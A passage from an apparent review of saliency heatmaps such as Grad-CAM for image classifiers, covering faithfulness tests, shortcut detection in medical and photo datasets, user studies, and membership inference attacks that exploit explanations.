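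The best-scoring method depended on what replaced the removed pixels. With the most important pixels removed first, gradient times input ranked highest if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest if it was random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient times input last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large plain areas, and overwriting these with a single colour loses little information. A single-colour fill also leaves edges partly visible, because recolouring all the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but doesn't erase it.

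The tests were even less consistent from one picture to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is how much the rankings of the methods disagree between pictures and Dₑ how much they would disagree by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Statisticians often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Many were below 0.2. An average over thousands of pictures may therefore identify the best method overall but not the best one for the next picture.

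Different tests also scored the same maps differently. Scores from the one-pixel test correlated at between 0 and 0.34 with those from removing the most important pixels first, depending on the method. Even when the tests differed only in what replaced the removed pixels, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.77. The study used one small network and did not include Grad-CAM, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Guided backpropagation also had mixed results, doing worse than random on ROAR but well in the blurring test by Binder and colleagues.

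### A case study with breast MRI scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, examines the same problem in a medical setting and includes Grad-CAM. The researchers used 1,022 scans from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained on 792 scans and tested on 116, with no patient in both groups. Their classifier processes each slice of a scan with one transformer and combines the slices with a second. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly. It was better at recognising cancer, giving a malignant scan a higher cancer score than a non-malignant one 81% of the time.

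They compared seven saliency methods. Five explain a chosen class: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, and three that combine attention weights with gradients (Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR). The other two, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only attention weights, so their maps are the same for every class.

The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and did so in four ways. Three replaced the patches with black or white values outside the range of the scans, or with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no fill because it excludes the removed patches from the transformer's attention computation. The table gives the deletion areas for the main methods, averaged over the three classes, where lower is better.

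| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to how unusual the patched images look. If any black patch disrupts the network, its location matters little. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. Someone who tested only with black patches would have concluded that none of the methods worked.

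Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led in every column. Which of them came first depended on the fill, with differences within the margin of error, and on the measure. With attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 versus 0.117), and Grad-CAM did slightly better on insertion (0.637 versus 0.621, compared with 0.505 for a random order).

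To compare class-specific methods fairly with methods that don't explain a particular class, the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. With the averaged maps, Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Grad-CAM's advantage thus seems to depend on explaining a particular class. However, the averaged version is a poor substitute for Grad-CAM because it also uses absolute gradients, which mix evidence for a class with evidence against it.

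Grad-CAM's clear lead over HiResCAM is unexpected, since HiResCAM was meant to be more faithful. But HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover a network with a transformer after the explained layer. If the gradients there are noisy, averaging them may help, as Cai argued. Grad-CAM's more diffuse maps may also suit the test. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one network and 116 test scans.

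Every class-specific method highlighted the lesion in the malignant scan that the researchers show, but the methods' deletion areas over the whole test set ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. Looking at the heatmaps would therefore not have shown how much removing the highlighted regions changes the prediction.

### Tests with a known answer

All these tests have to infer which regions mattered from how the network's output changes when the picture is damaged. An alternative is to build the data so that the answer is known in advance. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. For one group of networks, they put the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. For a second group, they put it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it didn't help. For a third,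 they left it out.

The first group learned to rely on the watermark. Given a picture of a dog and one of a cat, these networks gave the dog the higher dog score 92% of the time when the watermark was a useful clue, but only 79% of the time when it wasn't. A good map should therefore give the watermark much more weight for these networks than for the others.

The maps showed almost no such difference. Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. All five marked the watermark whenever it was visible, even for networks trained without one. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while the network's training explained at most 3%. An edge detector produced similar pictures.

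The result counts against using such maps to learn what a network picked up in training, but it doesn't prove that every highlighted watermark was an error. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them (87% instead of 90% on the same measure), so the watermark did affect their output. A network trained on the balanced pictures might also use the watermark to infer what the animal beneath it looks like. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, and doing so had also made Integrated Gradients look insensitive in the randomisation tests.

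Grad-CAM was not among their five methods. It failed Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test, the most directly relevant one with a known answer, by highlighting the hidden strip.

### How faithful is Grad-CAM on these tests?

Grad-CAM usually finds regions that matter. In the breast MRI study, removing them lowered the network's confidence much faster than removing random patches did, with three of the four removal methods. But Grad-CAM also highlights regions that the network can't have used. It can still do well on a removal test, because a false highlight barely affects the result if it's removed after a correct one.

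Suppose the map in the worked example ranks the most important quarter of the picture first, followed by a quarter that the network doesn't use. The probabilities might then be 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.425. This is worse than 0.325 but well below the 0.55 of a random order. A good deletion score is therefore mainly evidence that a map includes the regions the network used, not that it leaves out the rest.

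Whether Grad-CAM is more faithful than other methods depends on the network and the test. RISE beat it on ImageNet. In the earlier deletion test, HiResCAM was slightly ahead of it on brain scans but well behind on breast scans. Grad-CAM's strong results with ROAR may be partly due to its coarse maps. All these results are averages over many pictures. If Grad-CAM's scores vary from picture to picture as much as those of the methods that Tomsett and colleagues tested, a radiologist can learn little from a good average about the one heatmap in front of her.

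## Do heatmaps help people find a classifier's errors and shortcuts?

A radiologist with a single heatmap can't check whether it is faithful, but a developer can look through hundreds of them, notice something odd, and then change the images to see whether the prediction changes too. Even an imperfect heatmap method may be good enough for finding errors this way.

Developers often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in real use. Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

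### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it was mistaking some female doctors for nurses and some male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. It then reached 90% on a more balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

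The map suggested a cause that the researchers could check by counting. They might also have found it without a map, by sorting the errors by gender, and the experiment doesn't show which method would have been quicker. If the 82% came from a less balanced test set, part of the gain came from the change of test set.

The best-known case is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image patches statistically. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and had excellent test accuracy. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they concentrated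 on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag.

The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked the tags for years. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) later used a different kind of heatmap to find the same shortcut in a network trained to treat horses as anomalies. That network also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

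In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of several recent publications. The negative X-rays came from one American hospital's collection of 112,120 images, and the 408 positive ones came from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

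To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped random patches of the same size, only 4 of 1,000 swaps raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds more.

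The doctor and COVID-19 networks had already done badly on new data before anyone consulted a heatmap, so the maps helped to explain a known failure. But testing on new data won't always reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that some of the COVID-19 network's shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also worked at the Spanish hospitals, so a test there would overstate how well the network recognises the disease. The horse classifier is a stronger case for heatmaps, because its test accuracy did not reveal a problem.

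Even a visible shortcut is easy to miss when people read heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in PASCAL VOC and saw nothing wrong with how their neural network recognised aeroplanes. They then used SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps within a class. In one group, the highlights were at the borders of the pictures, where software had added padding to make them square. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the predictions.

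### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

We can't tell from published successes how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because a missed shortcut usually stays unknown. Researchers can measure this by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put all the birds in their training pictures in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell skies from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

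The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods, not including Grad-CAM, with a mask that marked only the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, but below 0.08 for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two that had done best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the network. The researchers concluded that the methods could reveal this kind of shortcut. The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the maps for those pictures looked much the same as those from a network trained with the right labels.

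Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds, and maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For the three methods in that order, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second network's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, and mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

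*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated part of this study with a program in place of the participants. The program could detect a network trained on wrong labels from the predictions alone. With saliency maps, its accuracy was only 50% to 65%.

A map that marks a shortcut is useful only if maps for networks that ignore the shortcut don't mark it too. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other pictures switched the network's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than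 10%. They then ran both kinds of network on pictures with the signal.

The table shows how closely the maps for tagged pictures resembled a mask that marked only the tag, measured by SSIM.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
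| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also, to a large extent, when it didn't. On the dog photographs the scores were nearly equal, and plain gradients scored higher for the normal network. A highlighted tag therefore gives a developer little reason to conclude that the network used it. Clark and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 experiment with watermarks. Neither study included Grad-CAM, but it produced highlights in a strip that the network couldn't use, which suggests that it can raise false alarms too.

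A developer who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at pictures without it. On such hand X-rays, the gradient maps of the two networks had an SSIM of 0.37, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity. The maps differed, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, suggests that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks that learned a shortcut with explanations from networks that didn't, but a developer usually has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

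In the 2022 study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Without the warning, participants who saw only the predictions gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, so the maps made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. With the warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. The median was 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user.

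Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend saliency maps for confirming a suspected visible shortcut. The developer should choose pictures that contain the suspected feature and compute the map for the class that the feature might indicate. Because the maps can give false alarms, she should also move the feature to other pictures, as the researchers did with the horse tag and the X-ray markers.

The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties mattered, so a highlighted background could mean the network used its colour, texture or blur.

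*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to find shortcuts without heatmaps. The researchers trained networks called detectives to tell positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays by one irrelevant property. If a detective succeeds, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers used them to find sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but found none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

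Shortcuts are still a problem in medical imaging. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the shortcuts that networks use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason so few COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use. It offers tools that check X-rays before training, when developers can still correct the data.

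### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, people can also judge a map by how well it matches a radiologist's markings. As with the hand-drawn boxes around objects in photographs, this comparison tests plausibility, because the markings show where the disease is, not what the network used. Accepting a map on these grounds is a mistake that *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as confirmation bias.

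Poor overlap is also ambiguous, because the network may have relied on something else or the map may be wrong. It is still a good reason to investigate. DeGrave and colleagues found the X-ray markers by following up highlights outside the lungs.

In a similar comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues compared a question-answering model's Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked to find the answer, using 1,374 pairs of pictures and questions. The rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero. The maps therefore agreed slightly with where people looked, but we can't tell from this result whether the remaining disagreement comes from the model or from Grad-CAM.

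*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from September 2026, warns that clinicians mainly want to know whether a map matches plausible signs of disease, and may take a match as proof of faithfulness. It also calls a faithful map clinically uninformative if the network relies on a confounder. But a radiologist who saw such a map would know to disregard the prediction, which is arguably the most useful thing a map can offer. Clinicians may want something else from a map. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which they described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making", and a plausible map can serve that purpose even when the prediction is wrong.

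### What people can tell from a heatmap

The first user studies of Grad-CAM tested whether people could recognise which class a map explained. Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs containing two classes, such as a horse and a person, and showed 43 online workers a map for one of them. The workers named the right class 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but the workers were still wrong almost 40% of the time.

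In a second test, 54 workers judged which of two networks seemed more reliable, VGG-16 or the older, less accurate AlexNet. The researchers used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not see that VGG-16 made fewer mistakes. On a scale from −2 (AlexNet more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 more reliable), the average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. But the test involved only one pair of networks, and the workers may have favoured VGG-16 simply because its maps looked cleaner. The high score for guided backpropagation supports this explanation, because that method's maps hardly depend on the layers that distinguish between classes.

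*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether 320 lay participants could find a classifier's errors, which neither earlier test did. Each participant saw 30 test pictures with a network's predicted label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction. Others saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label. The study excluded plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their maps were too noisy to be useful in a pilot study.

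A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the network. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| What participants saw besides the label | Everyday ImageNet classes | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
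| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and similar training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Similar training pictures helped with everyday classes but made things worse with dog breeds, perhaps because lay people can't see the small differences between breeds. In a separate test with 11 AI experts on ImageNet, similar training pictures were also significantly more useful than Grad-CAM.

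The results for heatmaps look better without the adversarial pictures. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the remaining pictures by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday classes, a rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence level was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.77%. But the heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier also helped, so much of the benefit may come from drawing people's attention to the object. On dog breeds, people did worse than the rule, with or without heatmaps (about 76% compared with 81.14%).

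Nguyen and colleagues also found that a map's overlap with a hand-drawn box poorly predicted how much the map helped people. A map that scores higher on plausibility therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined whether explanations make people too confident, using nearly 1,000 participants, Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations contained some useful information,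 but far less than the participants' confidence in them would suggest.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's answers vary widely when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. This variation could affect the confidence ratings, but not the choice between four predictions. The paper's other objections concern classifiers that compare parts of a picture with training examples, so they don't apply to Grad-CAM.

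Heatmaps may be more useful for learning how a network behaves in general. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. Participants studied examples of a network's predictions with heatmaps, then predicted its output for new pictures without heatmaps. A given heatmap method helped much more in some scenarios than in others. Colin and colleagues conclude that improving the maps won't be enough and that people also need other kinds of information.

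People like having explanations even when these don't improve their decisions. Kim and colleagues asked lay people how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answers ranged from 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. Radiologists might answer differently, but if a hospital chose between two systems based on staff preference, heatmaps could lead it to buy the less accurate one.

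## Can an explanation reveal that an image was in the training set?

A developer who uses heatmaps to look for shortcuts can keep them private, but a hospital or company that returns a heatmap with every prediction lets outsiders submit pictures of their choice and study the results. Membership inference is the attempt to decide from such results whether a particular picture was a member of the training set. The attacker must already have the picture, so the most she can learn about a patient's scan is whether it was used in training.

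Knowing that someone's data was in a training set can be sensitive. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, describe a model that predicts the best treatment for a particular disease. Anyone who learns that the developers trained it on a patient's record can conclude that the patient has the disease. If the training set includes both healthy and ill people, membership reveals little more than that the hospital once scanned the patient. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, note that researchers carried out a similar attack on aggregate genetic data in 2008, and that Britain's data protection regulator lists membership inference as a threat in its guidance on auditing AI. Researchers also use the attack's success rate to measure how much a network reveals about individual training images.

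### Losses and shadow models

Membership inference is possible because networks usually overfit, meaning they fit their training pictures better than new ones. The loss, which measures this fit, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51. The simplest attack classifies a picture as a training picture if its loss is below a threshold.

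To choose the threshold, the attacker needs examples of members and non-members, but she doesn't know which pictures the target network trained on. She therefore trains a shadow model, a network of her own that imitates the target. Since she knows which pictures she trained it on, she can measure how its outputs differ between members and non-members. If most of the shadow model's members have a loss below 0.1 and most non-members have a loss above it, she uses 0.1 as the threshold for the target as well. Training the shadow model requires pictures similar to the target's training data. Most studies also assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture.

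If an attacker applies the same loss threshold to every picture, easy pictures will be misclassified as training members. A clear photograph of a horse, for example, will have a low loss whether or not the network trained on it. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for this by treating each picture separately. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the picture and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more closely. LiRA is much stronger than a single threshold, but it may require hundreds of shadow models.

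### Measuring confident accusations

Average accuracy can make a dangerous attack look harmless. If half of the candidates are members of the training set, an attack that identifies 1% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right 50.25% of the time. That is barely better than guessing about everyone, yet the people it identified have lost their privacy.

Recent studies therefore report the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. The attack gives each candidate a score, and the researchers set a threshold that only one non-member in a thousand exceeds. The TPR is the share of members whose scores exceed it.

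Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At 0.1% FPR, the attack wrongly labels 10 non-members as members. If its TPR is 5%, it also correctly labels 500 members, so 500 of the 510 images it labels as members are members. Random guessing at the same FPR would identify only 10 members.

A real attacker may face a much smaller share of members among the candidates. If one candidate in 100 is a member, 10,000 candidates include 100 members and 9,900 non-members. The same attack correctly flags 5 members and wrongly flags about 10 non-members, so only about a third of the people it flags are members. The attacker would need other evidence to be confident about any one person.

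### The size of the scores

Shokri and colleagues tested whether an explanation can give a member away through its variance,

Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − μ)²

where φᵢ is the score of feature i (a pixel, in the case of an image) and μ the average score. Their attack classes an example as a member if the variance is below a threshold. The gradients of the three-pixel model, 5, 2 and −1, average 2, so their variance is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. If all three gradients were a tenth as large, it would be 0.18. The variance thus depends strongly on how large the scores are, and Shokri and colleagues found no difference when they used the sum of the absolute scores instead.

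They expected members to have smaller scores because training pushes the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, away from the training examples. Far from the boundary, a small change to the input hardly affects the prediction. In a network with two classes, for example, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the class score. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for an uncertain prediction with p = 0.6, but only 0.0099 for a confident one with p = 0.99. Most saliency methods use maps of the class score, which lack this factor, so they may reveal less about membership in this respect.

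Shokri and colleagues ran the attack on six data sets, mostly 100 times each, with members making up half of the candidates. Plain gradients revealed membership in two data sets of yes-or-no features, one describing shoppers' purchases and the other hospital stays in Texas. Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation gave broadly similar but weaker results. The attacks failed on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) because the variance of the gradients differed too much from one picture to the next. They failed even though the CIFAR-100 networks were overfitted, classifying 97% of their training pictures correctly but only 29% of new ones.

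With SmoothGrad and LIME, the attack did no better than guessing in any experiment. This is weak evidence that LIME is safe, because LIME takes so long to compute that the researchers used networks trained on only 1,000 examples, and on the shopping data the gradient attack failed at that size too.

Shokri and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise members from the complete explanation, since the variance might be too crude a summary of a whole map. The network did only slightly better and still performed very poorly on CIFAR-10. When they combined explanations with other information, they found no evidence that the explanation revealed anything more to an attacker who already knew the loss, so the marginal leakage in these experiments was about zero. They did not test Grad-CAM.

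### Removing what the map highlights

In *Please Tell Me More* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues tried to recognise members directly from their Grad-CAM maps and also failed. At 0.1% FPR, a network given only the maps found between 0.0% and 0.1% of the members, no better than guessing. They then used the maps to decide which parts of the picture to remove.

They reasoned that a network relies more heavily on the key features of a picture it has trained on, so its confidence should fall further when those features are removed. This doesn't contradict Shokri and colleagues' argument that predictions for members are less sensitive, because their argument concerns tiny changes to the picture, whereas removing whole regions takes it far from the original. The attack has four steps.

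1. Submit the picture to the target and obtain the prediction and the map.
2. Remove a growing share of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and fill the gaps from neighbouring pixels as in ROAD.
3. Submit every altered picture to the target and record how far its confidence falls.
4. Pass these measurements, the original loss and the class to an attack network, which has learned from a shadow model how they differ between members and non-members.

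A statistical test selects the levels of removal that best separate the shadow model's members from its non-members. The attacker therefore needs the service to return probabilities as well as a heatmap, and to answer many queries about altered versions of the same picture.

Liu and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks, each on 10,000 pictures from one of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs to the classes of CIFAR-10. They trained a fourth on 1,500 pictures of German traffic signs from GTSRB. Each test used as many non-members as members. The removal curves contained information that the loss did not, since average confidence fell differently for members and non-members even among pictures with a loss below 0.01.

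With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, the attack found 5.0% of the members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 0.5% for the best of four older attacks that used only predictions. The heatmap may not account for all of this tenfold difference, because the new attack also queries the target differently. When Liu and colleagues let two of the older attacks use several altered copies of each picture, the better one found 1.1%.

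### What the controls show

Liu and colleagues ran the attack without a heatmap to separate the heatmap's contribution from the new method's. They divided each picture into segments of similar colour and texture, as LIME does, and removed some segments instead. The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older attack, predictions only | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
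| New attack without a map | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| New attack with Grad-CAM | 5.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from the new way of querying the target. The heatmap added 1.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the total gain. On CINIC-10, the heatmap accounted for the entire gain of 1.6 points. The difference of 0.1 points on GTSRB means little, because with 1,500 non-members, the one or two with the highest scores determine the threshold.

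The control isn't exact, since removing segments differs from removing individual pixels. In another test on CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the picture in a random order and kept the rest of the method the same. The attack then found 3.4% of the members, which would put the map's contribution at 1.6 points. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was slightly higher without a map (79.1% against 78.3%), so any benefit was limited to the images that the attack was most confident were members.

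In another control, the attacker used heatmaps of the shadow model, which she can compute without the service, instead of heatmaps of the target. With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, this version found 2.8% of the members. Liu and colleagues use the gap between 2.8% and 5.0% to measure what the target's precise explanations leak. But an attacker without the target's heatmaps would do better to remove segments, so 3.9% is the fairer baseline.

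Oksuz and colleagues give 2.2% to 3.7% as the representative result of this attack, but those figures are for the shadow model's maps. With the target model's own maps, results for the seven methods Liu and colleagues tested ranged from 4.3% to 5.2%. SmoothGrad had the highest figure and LIME had one of the lowest, although neither had leaked anything in the earlier variance attack.

An attacker with enough computing power would start from LiRA. On CIFAR-10, LiRA with 256 shadow models found 7.2% of the members, and adding the new attack's measurements raised this to 8.3%. With only 16 shadow models, the share rose from 1.1% to 2.6%. Liu and colleagues did not combine LiRA with the version of their attack that uses no map, so part of these gains may come from the extra queries rather than the maps.

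The same problem affects their highest figure for Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-100, an attack that estimates how a picture's loss changed during training found 5.8% of the members on its own and 15.8% when combined with the new method. Without a control, we can't say how much of the ten-point increase comes from the heatmap.

All of these networks were heavily overfitted. The CIFAR-100 network classified every training picture correctly but only 45.4% of new ones. Liu and colleagues also trained a better traffic sign network, which classified 90.9% of new pictures correctly, and their attack with Grad-CAM still outperformed the prediction-only attacks. They did not report how their attack without a map performed on that network.

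### Comparing each picture with itself

Huang and colleagues returned to the size of the scores, but used LiRA's method to account for differences between pictures. For each picture, the attacker computes maps from shadow models trained with it and others trained without it. She adds up the absolute values of the scores in each map, fits a bell curve to each group's totals, and checks which curve better fits the total from the target model's map.

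Suppose that the totals for one picture average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the shadow models have trained on it, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1 when they haven't. If the target's map has a total of 2.5, the ratio of the two curves at that point is

[exp(−0.5 · 1²) / 0.5] / [exp(−0.5 · 1.5²) / 1] ≈ 3.7

so this total is about 3.7 times as likely if the picture is a member. For another picture, a total of 2.5 might point the other way. A single threshold for all pictures can't take this into account.

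The researchers fine-tuned vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet, on 10,000 pictures each. They trained 33 such networks for each data set and used each in turn as the target, with the other 32 as shadow models. On CIFAR-10, at 0.1% FPR, a fixed threshold on the variance found about 0.1% of the members, no better than guessing. The new attack found 9.3% with plain gradients or gradient times input, 2.6% with Integrated Gradients, and 0.6% with an approximation of SHAP. This suggests that image gradients can contain a membership signal that differences between pictures normally hide. The networks classified 96% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so the leak does not require a network as overfitted as those of Liu and colleagues.

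LiRA found 5.4% of the members when it used the loss instead of the map. The gradient map was thus more useful to the attacker, but this difference is not the marginal leakage, because the attack replaced the loss with the map. Someone who already has the loss might gain little from the map if both contain much the same information. Huang and colleagues leave open whether combining them would make the attack stronger. They compared the two on one data set with one network design and call this comparison "a brief proof of concept".

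The results for plain gradients also varied widely between data sets. The attack found 1.2% of the members on traffic signs and 21% on Food 101, a collection of food photographs, but the Food 101 result had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between runs.

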